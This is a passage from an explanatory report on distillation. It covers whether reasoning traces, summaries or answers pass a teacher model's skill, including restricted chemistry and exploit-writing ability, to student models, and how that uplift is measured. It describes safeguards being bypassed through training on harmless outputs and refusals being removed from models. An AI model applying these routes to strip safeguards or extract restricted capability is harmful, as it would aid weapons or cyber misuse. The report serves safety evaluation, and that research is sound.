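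The maze result is hard to extend to large models because a maze's description contains everything needed to solve it, and the same algorithm produced every trace. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-weight model on mazes, but mazes are only one kind of puzzle. A student model is unlikely to learn an unfamiliar fact about chemistry from a trace about something else.

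*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the text of a trace helps produce the answer but doesn't faithfully explain the computation behind it, a position that fits both sets of results. Reading a set of traces is therefore not enough to know what a student model will learn from them.

### Skill from permitted work

Evidence that student models learn mainly from the structure of traces, rather than their content, makes it look less safe to protect restricted skills by hiding only the hazardous passages, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Traces from permitted maths and programming work might still teach habits such as testing an idea, noticing that it failed and trying another, which are useful both for proving a theorem and for exploiting a software flaw.

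Li, Cao and colleagues found another sign that students learn habits more than knowledge from traces. They trained some students with a method that updates fewer than 5% of the weights. Earlier research had found that this method works poorly for teaching new knowledge, but these students did about as well as those trained by updating all the weights. The researchers suggest that the students already had most of the knowledge they needed and learned how to use it from the traces.

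Skills can carry over from one setting to another. Lù and Reddy tested their web student on ServiceNow, a business platform outside its six training sites, and its success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. They didn't run the same test on the student trained without traces, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the traces.

Boizard and colleagues did make that comparison. When they trained students only on maths, the 14-billion-weight student trained on traces scored 90.3% on general multiple-choice questions, compared with 81.5% for the one trained on answers only. On general open-ended questions, the student trained on traces did slightly worse, scoring 69.2% against 70.8%. For the smallest student, with half a billion weights, the maths traces cut the score on open-ended questions from 31.8% to 8.2%. Skill from permitted work is therefore most likely to carry over to other tasks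 when the student is already fairly capable.

None of these experiments involved a restricted task, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that mathematical and scientific reasoning copied from a teacher model could affect fields relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The concern is probably stronger for cyber work because, as in ordinary programming, a model reads code, forms a guess, runs a test and learns from the error. Weapons work depends more on specialised facts and laboratory skill, which maths traces don't contain. Removing hazardous passages from traces would still keep those facts from the student model, so it could help even if the student could still learn the general reasoning skill.

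### Why the teacher's refusals don't come with the skill

A student model can also learn a skill without the teacher's safeguards, because the loss trains it only to predict the text in the training set. That text shows the teacher refusing dangerous requests only if someone sent it such requests and kept the refusals. A set of solved maths problems contains no refusals, so training on it doesn't teach the student to refuse.

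Developers also have a reason to discard refusals. Lù and Reddy kept only successful runs, and Li, Cao and colleagues kept only correct answers. Either rule would remove a refusal as a failed attempt. Other safeguards, such as filters that check requests and replies, run separately from the teacher model on the company's machines, so training on the model's outputs can't copy them.

The maths experiments include a harmless example of this selective copying. QwQ, the teacher, scored only 42.5% on a standard test of following instructions about how to reply, while the student scored 78.7% before training. After training on QwQ's traces, versions of the student scored between 70.6% and 75.8%. They had learned much of the teacher's skill at maths but mostly kept their own way of handling instructions. Li, Cao and colleagues didn't test refusals, but a student could keep those in the same way,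 since maths traces don't involve refusing requests.

The student may already have safeguards from its original developer, but training on traces might weaken them, because it can weaken abilities that the examples don't cover. On maths questions in several languages, the same students' scores fell from 42.3% to between 30% and 33%. A developer who wanted a safe student could add examples of refusals to the training set or put filters around the finished model, but someone copying a model to misuse it has no reason to do either.

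## How is uplift measured when the one helped is another model?

Researchers measure a student model's uplift by testing it before and after it trains on a teacher model's outputs. This costs far less than a trial with people, because a model can attempt a task hundreds of times without remembering its earlier attempts. But two teams studying the same teacher can report very different figures, because each chooses its own tasks, student, baseline, scoring method and token budget (how much text the student may write per attempt), and decides whether to train the student further before the test.

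### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 12 points means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the test is. Researchers therefore often report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the score difference between a weak and a strong model that the weak one closes after training:

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the score on the test, W is the weak model before training, F is the same model after training, and S is the strong model, usually the teacher. Suppose a student scores 20 before training and 32 afterwards, and its teacher scores 50. The PGR is (32 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 12/30 = 0.40, so training closed 40% of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student didn't improve, and 1 means it matched the teacher. The PGR is below 0 if training makes the student worse, and above 1 if the student outscores the teacher.

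*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces PGR to Burns and colleagues (2023), who studied how much a strong model (F) could learn from a weak supervisor (W). In distillation studies, the stronger model teaches the weaker one, so a PGR of 0.40 in one kind of study isn't comparable with 0.40 in the other.

PGR depends on the strong model's score as well as the student's. If the strong model scored 80 instead of 50, the same 12-point gain would give a PGR of 0.20. If it scored 24, the PGR would be 3.0, and a few lucky or unlucky answers from the strong model could change that figure enormously. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the weak model outscores the strong one.

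Averaging PGRs across tasks can also mislead, because it gives every task equal weight, however small the initial gap between student and teacher. If the student also improves from 40 to 48 on a second task, where the teacher again scores 50, its PGR on that task is 0.80 and its average over both tasks is 0.60. But the student gained only 20 of a possible 40 points in total, or half.

### Total uplift and uplift from the trace

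The PGR of 0.40 uses an untrained student as its baseline, so it includes everything the trained student gained from training. To measure uplift from the trace, the baseline should be a student trained on the same teacher's answers and summaries. The table extends the invented example, in which the student trained on full traces and answers scores 32 and the teacher scores 50. Each row uses a different baseline.

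| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain from full traces | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| Student trained on internet text | 21 | 11 | 38% |
| Student trained on its own outputs | 22 | 10 | 36% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 28 | 4 | 18% |
| Student trained on answers and summaries | 30 | 2 | 10% |

In this example, a paper could truthfully report that distillation closed 40% of the gap. But hiding the traces would have prevented only 2 points of the 12-point gain, because the student could have got the other 10 from text that the company already shows.

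Each of the other baselines can rule out a different explanation for the student's improvement. If the student improves after training on its own outputs, the practice or the format helped, and the teacher's knowledge wasn't needed. If it improves just as much after training on internet text, the teacher provided only what was already public.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on the choice of comparison model, as results on harmless maths show. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on reasoning from three commercial models. They compared it with the same model before this training and with one trained only on question-answer pairs.

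| Student | School word problems | Harder maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Trained on questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Trained on Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Trained on GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, the gain was at least 48 points whichever baseline was used. On the harder problems, Claude's reasoning added 15 points compared with the untrained student but only 5 compared with the student trained on answers. Gemini's reasoning added 11 points by the first comparison and less than one by the second.

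Allouah and colleagues call this reasoning "traces" when they report the scores and "summaries" in their introduction. They probably used summaries, since the companies hide the full text. If so, the experiment measures what summaries add to answers, and the value of the full trace remains unknown.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the traces more cleanly by holding the answers fixed. *TraceForge* (2026) compares two student models trained on the same answers from Claude Fable 5 but with traces from different sources. Another student trains on a different model's answers and traces. The paper warns against attributing that student's score to the traces, because its answers were different too.

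### The student, its budget and further training

A student's starting score may reflect what it refuses to do as well as what it can't do. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to train it to be as capable as possible at risky biology and cyber tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the normal version scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. Comparing that version with the trained one would count willingness to answer as skill, so the researchers also tested a version trained only to stop refusing.

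The gpt-oss researchers used reinforcement learning rather than a teacher's traces, but their baselines are also relevant to distillation. They compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models to estimate how much its release would add to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, another downloadable model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers didn't give those other models the extra training, and they acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with them. A distillation study has a similar problem if its student is weaker than the best downloadable model, because the PGR may be large even though an attacker could have started from a higher score.

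Uplift also depends on how much training material is available. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes that researchers report how many requests the student's developer can send to the teacher, how many different questions the developer has, and what the service shows in reply. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions and one answer to each of 10,000 questions both take 10,000 requests, but a student may learn different things from them. The proposal doesn't count computation on the developer's own machines, so it measures how much a service gives away rather than the cost of the whole project.

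Token budgets can favour one student over another. A student trained on traces writes a lot before it answers. If the test stops each attempt after 2,000 tokens, that student may fail only because it is still reasoning, while a student trained on answers has already finished. A budget of 20,000 tokens could reverse the result. On long tasks, researchers may instead limit the number of turns. In each turn, the model acts and then sees what happened.

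OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised for security work. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI found that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol did best on an exploit-writing test with a limit of 300 turns, but that its lead narrowed when the limit was 600. A study that reports only one limit can't show whether a lead comes from greater skill or from reaching the solution in fewer steps.

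Most studies test the student model right after distillation, although a serious developer would probably train it further. In maths experiments, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found that a performance gap between two students can almost vanish once both have had reinforcement learning. Testing right after distillation can therefore overstate the lasting value of the better training text.

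### Restricted chemistry from harmless answers

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight restricted chemistry tasks. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, after filtering out substances that might be useful for weapons. They then tested Llama on the restricted tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an Anthropic model that has safeguards but writes no separate reasoning trace. The strong score came from the same Claude model with its safeguards bypassed.

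The student model closed 38.8% of the gap under the study's preferred scoring method. Three other students also improved, and the smallest of these, with 8 billion weights, closed 24.7%. The questions were all harmless, so Claude had no reason to refuse them.

The researchers started from a version of Llama that someone had already modified not to refuse. This avoids the problem with refusals in the gpt-oss tests but creates another, since the modification might have damaged the model and the training might only have repaired that damage. They checked this on harmless chemistry tasks scored from 0 to 8. The original Llama scored 0.87, the modified one 0.81 and the trained one 1.41. Repair could therefore explain about a tenth of the improvement.

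PGR is unreliable when Claude's lead over the untrained student is small, so the researchers counted a task only if that lead was at least four times its standard error, a measure of how much the lead might vary by chance.

### Two ways to score an answer

Nobody carried out the procedures that the models wrote, so the researchers had to score the text. They did this in two ways.

A keyword rubric lists technical details, such as temperatures and materials, that often appear in a strong model's answers to the task. The score is the share of these details that the student's answer contains. This is quick and consistent, but an answer can include all the right words and still put the steps in an impossible order. The rubric also gives every detail the same weight, though one mistake may slightly reduce the yield and another may ruin the procedure.

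In anchored comparison, another model judges the student's answer against reference answers, called anchors. The researchers split each task into three or four subgoals. On each subgoal, the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the student's answer with several anchors for accuracy, detail and whether the steps made sense together. The final score averages the differences and runs from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be free of mistakes, because they serve only as a fixed point for comparing different models.

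The main result, PGR, was 38.8% by anchored comparison but 61.5% by rubric for the same student and tasks.

To find out which method was more reliable, the researchers hired chemistry experts to compare 120 pairs of answers on four of the tasks. The experts judged which answer would be more useful to a novice carrying out the steps, and how strongly they preferred it. Separately, another model inserted mistakes into good answers, and the researchers counted how many of the mistakes lowered the score. The table also includes a crude rule that always prefers the longer answer.

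| Test | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts' choice | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Correlation with the strength of their preference | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Planted mistakes caught | 50.9% | 10.5% | – |

The rubric was barely better than the length rule at predicting which answer the experts would choose, and worse at predicting how strongly they preferred it. It also gave low scores to published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry. These contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, roughly the same as Llama's answers, while Claude's contained 82%. Anchored comparison ranked the published procedures first, with 4.6 points against 2.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Llama. Kaunismaa and colleagues think this test exaggerates the rubric's faults, because the published procedures were harder than the restricted tasks and the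 model answers behind the rubric were probably less accurate.

The 88% comes from a comparison in which the judge saw the two answers side by side without anchors, whereas the main results come from comparisons with anchors. The figure is therefore more direct evidence of the judge's grasp of chemistry than of the final scores' accuracy. The judge also missed half of the planted mistakes, and it caught only 72.6% of the most obvious ones.

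Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the teacher and one source of the anchors, so the judge might have favoured a student that had learned to write like Claude. To test this, the researchers trained students on Claude's harmless answers about other subjects, with similar length and format. Training on biology answers closed 16.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for answers about the most closely related chemistry. One of the eight tasks was mainly biological, so the figure for the chemistry tasks alone is probably below 16.9%. Style may account for a little of the uplift, but most of it seems to depend on the subject of the training answers.

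That result is hard to reconcile with the maths experiments, in which students trained on maths traces also improved on general multiple-choice questions. The difference may be because answers mostly teach a subject, while traces also teach habits that are useful in other subjects. The chemistry study can't test this because none of its students were trained on traces.

### Answer length and other sources of the gain

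Longer answers scored better under both methods. A long text is more likely to contain a rubric's keywords, and a judge tends to count extra detail as an improvement. On the task where Llama's score depended most on length, another 1,000 characters added 0.14 points, or about 11% of the gap. Lengthening an answer from 4,000 to 8,000 characters could therefore appear to close 44% of the gap, more than the study's main result, without improving the chemistry.

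To prevent this, the researchers instructed all the models to write about 6,200 characters and discarded test answers that missed the target by more than 1,000. They also controlled the length of the training examples, because a student tends to write at the length it learned. A comparison between traces and summaries would need a similar control, because students trained on traces may also write longer answers, and a judge could mistake length for skill.

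The researchers also trained students on similar amounts of text from other sources, and the results make it unlikely that just any chemistry text would have worked. Llama models trained on Llama's own answers improved little or not at all. A student trained on open chemistry textbooks did slightly worse than before, with a PGR of −4.6%. Rewriting the textbooks as questions and answers gave a PGR of −1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the textbook format wasn't the main problem.

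The textbooks covered school and undergraduate chemistry, which is only a small part of what is public. This baseline shows that Claude's answers taught more than the textbooks did, but it doesn't show that they taught more than the professional literature could have.

The researchers also tried putting examples of Claude's answers in Llama's instructions without training it. The best result was a PGR of 17.5%, with 20 examples, and adding more didn't help. Training therefore probably did more than remind the model what a good answer looks like, although the settings differed slightly from the main experiment.

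The training may have taught Llama some new facts, though not reliably. On one task, the share of Llama's answers that described a correct overall method rose from zero before training to 11% afterwards. On another task, it fell from 23% to zero. An average PGR doesn't show losses like this.

### More data and stronger teachers

On some tasks, the student model kept improving as the training set grew to 10,000 examples, while on others it gained almost nothing after 500. This experiment predates the controls for answer length, so longer answers may explain some of the improvement.

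Stronger teachers helped the same student more on the restricted tasks, with further gains from each newer Anthropic or OpenAI model, even though the questions were still harmless. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the student's PGR reached 71.1%, and about 180% on one task.

These figures all use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, even when a newer model did the teaching. That makes the teachers comparable, but it doesn't mean the student closed 71.1% of the gap to Claude 4 Opus. Suppose the untrained student scores 20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 50 and the trained student scores 41. The PGR is 21/30, or 70%. If the newer model that taught the student scores 70, the student has closed only 21/50, or 42%, of the gap to its teacher. The 70% better indicates how dangerous the student has become relative to a known model, while the 42% better indicates how much of its teacher's ability it has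 copied.

The researchers also tested how much protection Claude's refusals provided. A student trained on restricted answers, excluding the substances in the test, closed 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the student trained on harmless answers. Blocking restricted answers therefore removed about a third of the gain. Stronger filters also blocked almost all of the original harmless questions, but the researchers found other harmless material that got through. Training on it closed 49.0% of the gap, about the same as training on answers from a model without those filters.

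None of this uplift came from hidden traces, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't produce any. The study shows that a good deal of restricted skill can pass through ordinary answers, and hiding traces wouldn't have prevented that. Traces could still add a lot, but to measure how much, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a reasoning model as the teacher and train separate copies of the student on its answers alone, on answers with reasoning summaries, and on answers with full traces.

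The judge might be inconsistent when comparing students trained on summaries with students trained on full traces, because their answers would probably be similar in quality. When Kaunismaa and colleagues had Gemini judge the same pair of answers repeatedly, 76.0% of its points were consistent if one answer came from Claude and the other from Llama, but only 59.9% were if both came from Claude. The researchers would therefore need many more judgements to detect a difference between the two groups of students.

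### From a better text to a finished task

The chemistry experts judged only how useful the answers looked, so a higher score for a written procedure doesn't mean that anyone could complete it. In the biology trial described earlier, access to leading models barely changed how many novices finished.

PGR can give different results for partial progress and for success, even without practical obstacles such as a lack of skill or materials. For example, a task might have ten steps and fail if any one of them goes wrong. The student might get each step right 80% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, while the teacher gets each step right 95% of the time. In this example, a mistake in one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another.

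| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual steps correct | 80% | 90% | 95% | 67% |
| Whole task completed | 11% | 35% | 60% | 49% |

Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to misuse. And if the strong model can't complete the task, a student could close the whole gap and still fail every time.

The biology tests for gpt-oss also consisted mostly of written questions. After training, the model outscored human experts on one set of free-response questions but did worse than they did at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Using only the first test would have made the model look more useful in a laboratory than the second test suggests.

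Cyber tasks allow a more direct check because the work takes place on a computer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can confirm whether it succeeded, so researchers can count completed attacks instead of asking a judge which description looks better.

The test system, with its planted weakness, may be much simpler than a real network. Wallace and colleagues also used simulated networks, where a model must combine several steps to complete an attack, but these were still less complex than a real company's systems. They regard a poor result on such tests as strong evidence that a model lacks important skills, but a good result doesn't prove that it could carry out a serious attack.

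## Do full traces pass on more cyber skill than summaries?

An experiment that OpenAI published on 20 November 2026 suggests that full traces pass on more cyber skill than summaries, at least when the student model can use many tokens to reason. OpenAI trained one student on a teacher model's full traces and another on the summaries that customers can see, then tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws. At the largest token budget, the full-trace student led by 9.8 points on one test and 7.8 on the other. At a small budget, the summary student did better on exploit writing.

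This comparison comes close to directly measuring uplift from the trace, because the baseline is a student model trained on text that OpenAI already gives out.

### The teacher and the two students

The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reproduces the scores from OpenAI's chart and describes how the experiment worked. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, presumably about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. It worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same starting model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full reasoning.

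The training had two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then lightweight reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI tested the students before and after the second stage.

### Exploiting a known flaw

One of the two tests was *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which is built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack on a standard version of V8 with its usual defences switched on. It doesn't have to find the flaw itself, because it gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem.

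Most attempts get only part of the way, so the test gives partial credit. Lee and Brumley divided an attack into 16 achievements, called flags, and grouped these into five tiers. The table also shows on how many of the study's 41 bugs two models reached each tier. The models were GPT-5.5, a public OpenAI model, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the public couldn't use.

| What the model must show | Flags | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
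|---|---|---|---|
| Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| The flaw makes the program misbehave | 3 | 27 | 37 |
| It has some control of memory inside V8's protected area | 4 | 13 | 35 |
| It can get at memory outside that area | 5 | 2 | 21 |
| It can redirect the program or run code of its own | 2 | 1 | 18 |

Running one's own code is the most serious outcome. Anthropic compares it to taking control of an entire browser tab.

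A program awards the flags without a human or model judge. It changes the hidden values between checks, so a model can't pass by copying a memory address that worked once. In the main runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit for them.

This test gives partial credit, so a score of 36% doesn't mean that the student could exploit 36% of the bugs. If every flag counts equally, a model that reaches the faulty code in all 41 cases and does nothing else would score 2/16, or 12.5%. Lee and Brumley treat that tier as a floor because the patch shows where to look. A model that also makes every program misbehave would score 5/16, or 31%. A student could score 36% without completing a single attack. The weights behind OpenAI's percentages may differ, but the scores would still include partial credit.

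Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per bug and counted a flag if any run earned it. This suits their aim of finding the most a model can do, but it raises scores. A model that earns a flag in a third of single runs, on average, would get credit for it in 70% of sets of three. Single-run scores are therefore not comparable with best-of-three scores.

### Finding a flaw and triggering it

The other test was *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gives the model less information than ExploitBench but also requires less of it. The model is told which part of the source code to search, what type of flaw is there and what kind of error to expect, but not the exact location or an example that triggers the flaw. It has 90 minutes to find the flaw and write an input that triggers it. The instructions forbid fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs until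 something breaks, because the test is meant to measure reasoning about code.

The current version has 344 bugs: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the equivalent part of the Firefox browser) and 137 in the kernel of the Linux operating system. The score is the share of bugs solved, with no partial credit.

A program can crash because of a bug other than the one being tested, so the test runs each submission on the vulnerable version, a version with the specific fix and the latest version. A language model then judges from the three results whether the submission triggered the right flaw. When Lee and colleagues checked these judgements, 99.1% of the solutions the model credited were correct, and it had credited 97.2% of all correct solutions.

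GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% of the bugs, the older GPT-5.4 solved 39.0%, and GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, solved 3.8%. These scores give only a rough sense of scale for OpenAI's students, because OpenAI limited tokens rather than minutes and may have used a different version of the test. Lee and Brumley describe SEC-bench Pro as covering only the two browser engines.

The two research teams disagree about which part of the work matters most. Lee and Brumley regard a crash as a low bar, since much of the skill in an attack comes afterwards. Lee and colleagues object to tests that give the model information a real bug hunter would lack. OpenAI was sensible to use both SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, because a student model that had learned only to read patches would do badly on the first, and one that had learned only to cause crashes would get stuck on the second.

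### The scores

All scores are percentages, and the last column is the full-trace student's lead in points.

| Test | Stage | Token budget | Summary student | Full-trace student | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
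| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

The token budgets are weighted counts of what the student writes, so 520,000 isn't a plain count of words or pieces of words.

Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the full-trace and summary students on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. As a ratio, the full-trace student's advantage shrank on both benchmarks. Its score fell from 1.46 to 1.37 times the summary student's on ExploitBench, and from almost nine times to 1.25 times on SEC-bench Pro.

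The summary student's jump on SEC-bench Pro, from 1.5% to 30.6%, is the largest change in the table. Light reinforcement learning is unlikely to have taught it that much about browser security. It more likely had much of the skill already but kept failing for a simpler reason that the training corrected, such as giving up early or not saving a finished attempt. If so, the 11.8-point gap before reinforcement learning overstates the difference in what the students knew.

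Reinforcement learning also mattered more than whether the student was trained on summaries or full traces. At the largest budget, the summary student scored 26.2% and 30.6% on the two tests after reinforcement learning, while the full-trace student scored 20.3% and 13.3% before it. A developer with only summaries and some computing power could therefore overtake one who had full traces but did no reinforcement learning. A developer who had full traces and also used reinforcement learning would still be ahead of both.

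Even that student scored far below the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. If the teacher would have scored 100% under the students' conditions, the summary student was 73.8 points behind it, and full traces closed 9.8 points, or 13%, of that gap.

### Why the lead may reverse at small budgets

With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the full-trace student scored 13.6%. When the budget was raised about 32-fold, the summary student gained 8.2 points, reaching 26.2%, while the full-trace student gained 22.4 points, reaching 36.0%.

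A likely explanation is that the full-trace student, which had learned to reason at length, often ran out of tokens before submitting anything. Summaries go from one main step to the next, so a student trained on them makes an attempt sooner but may be worse at recovering if it fails. OpenAI did not test this interpretation. Counting each student's runs that ended without a submission would help confirm it.

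A time limit had a similar effect in the SEC-bench Pro study. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 22.3% of the V8 bugs, because it ran out of time on about two-thirds of them. Among the runs it finished, it solved 61.1%, a larger share than any other model. The 22.3% figure reflects speed as well as skill, though the 61.1% figure probably overstates the model's skill because the finished runs may have involved easier bugs.

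Lee and Brumley limited ExploitBench to 300 turns rather than a number of tokens, partly because the models they tested differed about threefold in how much they wrote per turn, and a token limit would have penalised the wordy ones. OpenAI's token budgets do penalise wordy models, so the small-budget comparison is a fair test of how efficiently the student models use tokens but a poor test of what they learned.

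The reversal might also be chance. On 41 bugs, 4.4 points is equivalent to full credit on fewer than two.

For misuse, the large budget usually matters more, since someone trying to break into a valuable system can run a model for a long time. But an attacker with 520,000 tokens could instead give the summary student about 32 short attempts rather than one long one. We can't tell from the students' scores at a single budget which would work better. Repeated attempts at the same bug tend to fail in the same way, so 32 of them help much less than 32 independent attempts would.

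### How much the students learned in total

The gap between the students' scores doesn't show how much either learned from the teacher in total. Measuring that would require a third copy of the starting model, trained with the same reinforcement learning but none of the teacher's text. 日本時事新聞 gives no score for such a student.

The estimated effect of hiding traces depends heavily on the third student's missing ExploitBench score. The table shows three invented values for that score alongside the real scores of 26.2% and 36.0%.

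| Invented score without the teacher's text | Total gain from full traces | Gain that summaries also give | Share that hiding traces prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.0 | 21.2 | 32% |
| 15% | 21.0 | 11.2 | 47% |
| 25% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 89% |

The 9.8-point gap is consistent with either the first case or the last. In the first, summaries would still pass on most of the skill. In the last, summaries would be nearly harmless, because almost everything the student learned from its teacher would come from the full traces.

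The news report also doesn't mention a student model trained on answers alone. Without one, the experiment can't show whether the summaries themselves pass on cyber skill. OpenAI could reduce copying further by shortening or withdrawing the summaries if they add a lot to the answers, but withdrawing them would inconvenience customers for no benefit if they add nothing.

### Chance, data and computing power

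The report gives no error ranges or repeated runs either. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for SEC-bench Pro. If two models solve shares p and q of n bugs, the standard error of the difference is about

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ n]

The standard error of the difference between 30.6% and 38.4% on 344 bugs is 3.6 points. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and the 7.8-point gap is just above that. If OpenAI used only the 207 browser bugs, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the gap would be less than two standard errors. The 11.8-point gap before reinforcement learning is well above two standard errors in both cases.

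This calculation treats the two results as independent samples of bugs. Both students presumably attempted the same bugs, which would make the comparison more precise than the formula implies. But the calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Training the same model twice on the same text can produce students with different scores, and only repeating the training would show how much they differ. The full-trace student led in all four comparisons at the largest budget, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but the four comparisons rely on the same training runs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

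ExploitBench is harder to assess because it has only 41 bugs. A lead of 9.8 points equals full credit on four of them. Lee and Brumley also found that results varied from run to run. On bugs where a model gained some control of V8's memory at least once, it typically did so in only 60% to 80% of its runs.

webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on full traces "generally" did better after fine-tuning, and that the advantage persisted at higher budgets after reinforcement learning. This wording is more cautious than a claim that full traces always win, and it fits the scores better.

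Neither news report gives the size of the training set, so it is unclear how large a leak would have to be to worry a company. A modest leak could be valuable if a few thousand traces were enough, as they were in some of the maths experiments. If the students needed millions, only a large and organised collection effort would succeed, and a company might do better to look for those efforts than to block every request.

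Using the same number of examples wouldn't give both students equal training, because full traces are longer and take more computing power. Some of the full-trace student's lead might come from the extra training rather than from anything special in the traces. For a developer with a fixed budget, a fairer comparison would use the leftover computing power to give the summary student more examples or more reinforcement learning.

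### Does protecting traces limit the transfer of skill?

OpenAI concludes that large numbers of full traces can teach a student skills beyond the tasks the teacher was doing when it produced them, even if OpenAI permits those tasks. It therefore expects that protecting traces will limit how much capability a copy gains. Its results support a modest version of this. When both students had summaries and plenty of tokens, the one without full traces was weaker on two different tests. This is better evidence than the maths experiments provide, because exploit writing is itself a restricted skill.

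The permitted work was similar to the restricted work, though. Lee and Brumley point out that defenders also reproduce bugs and work out what an attacker could do with them, so the teacher's traces may have contained much of what the tests measure. Training another pair of students on programming traces alone would be a stricter test of whether general skill carries over, and would show whether a company could protect itself by hiding only the traces of security work.

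The experiment also doesn't show how long the advantage lasts. OpenAI gave its students only light reinforcement learning, which widened the gap on ExploitBench and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro. In maths, Javaheri and colleagues found that text available from current services could match full traces once the student had more of this training. Cyber tasks might differ because correct attempts are much rarer, and a student learns nothing from rewards until it sometimes succeeds. A student that starts from better traces would then have more successes to learn from. That would explain the result on ExploitBench, but not the one on SEC-bench Pro.

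Both students were also trained from the same starting model. A stronger starting model might gain less from traces because it already has most of the habits it would learn from them, or it might gain more, as the larger students did in the maths experiments. This uncertainty matters most for the best downloadable models.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, and it published the scores in the same document as new protections that sharply reduced successful extraction in its own tests. It also chose the teacher, the student and the tests. But it published the small-budget result, which weakens its case, and outsiders could hardly have run this experiment, because they don't have its full traces.

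OpenAI plans further tests with other student models and training procedures. Two more students, one trained on answers and one given reinforcement learning alone, would help show how much of the skill a student already gains from summaries.

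## Does hiding traces help while summaries and answers stay visible?

If summaries and answers stay visible, hiding traces may do little to stop a capable developer from copying a model's skill at maths. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student model on approximate traces rebuilt from text that customers can see. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well on hard maths problems as a student trained on the full traces. In OpenAI's experiment, a student trained on full traces still did better on cyber tasks after reinforcement learning than one trained on summaries. The two results are compatible, mainly because OpenAI used the summaries as they were instead of rebuilding traces from them.

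### Testing after reinforcement learning

All the earlier tests of distillation defences that Javaheri and colleagues knew of, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, stopped right after distillation. Many developers keep training their models after this step. DeepSeek, for example, made R1 with three cycles of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared distillation, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence, using the same maths questions for each. The table shows average percentage scores on three tests. GSM8K consists of school word problems, while Minerva Math and MATH500 both draw on the same collection of competition problems.

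| Student (billions of weights) | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
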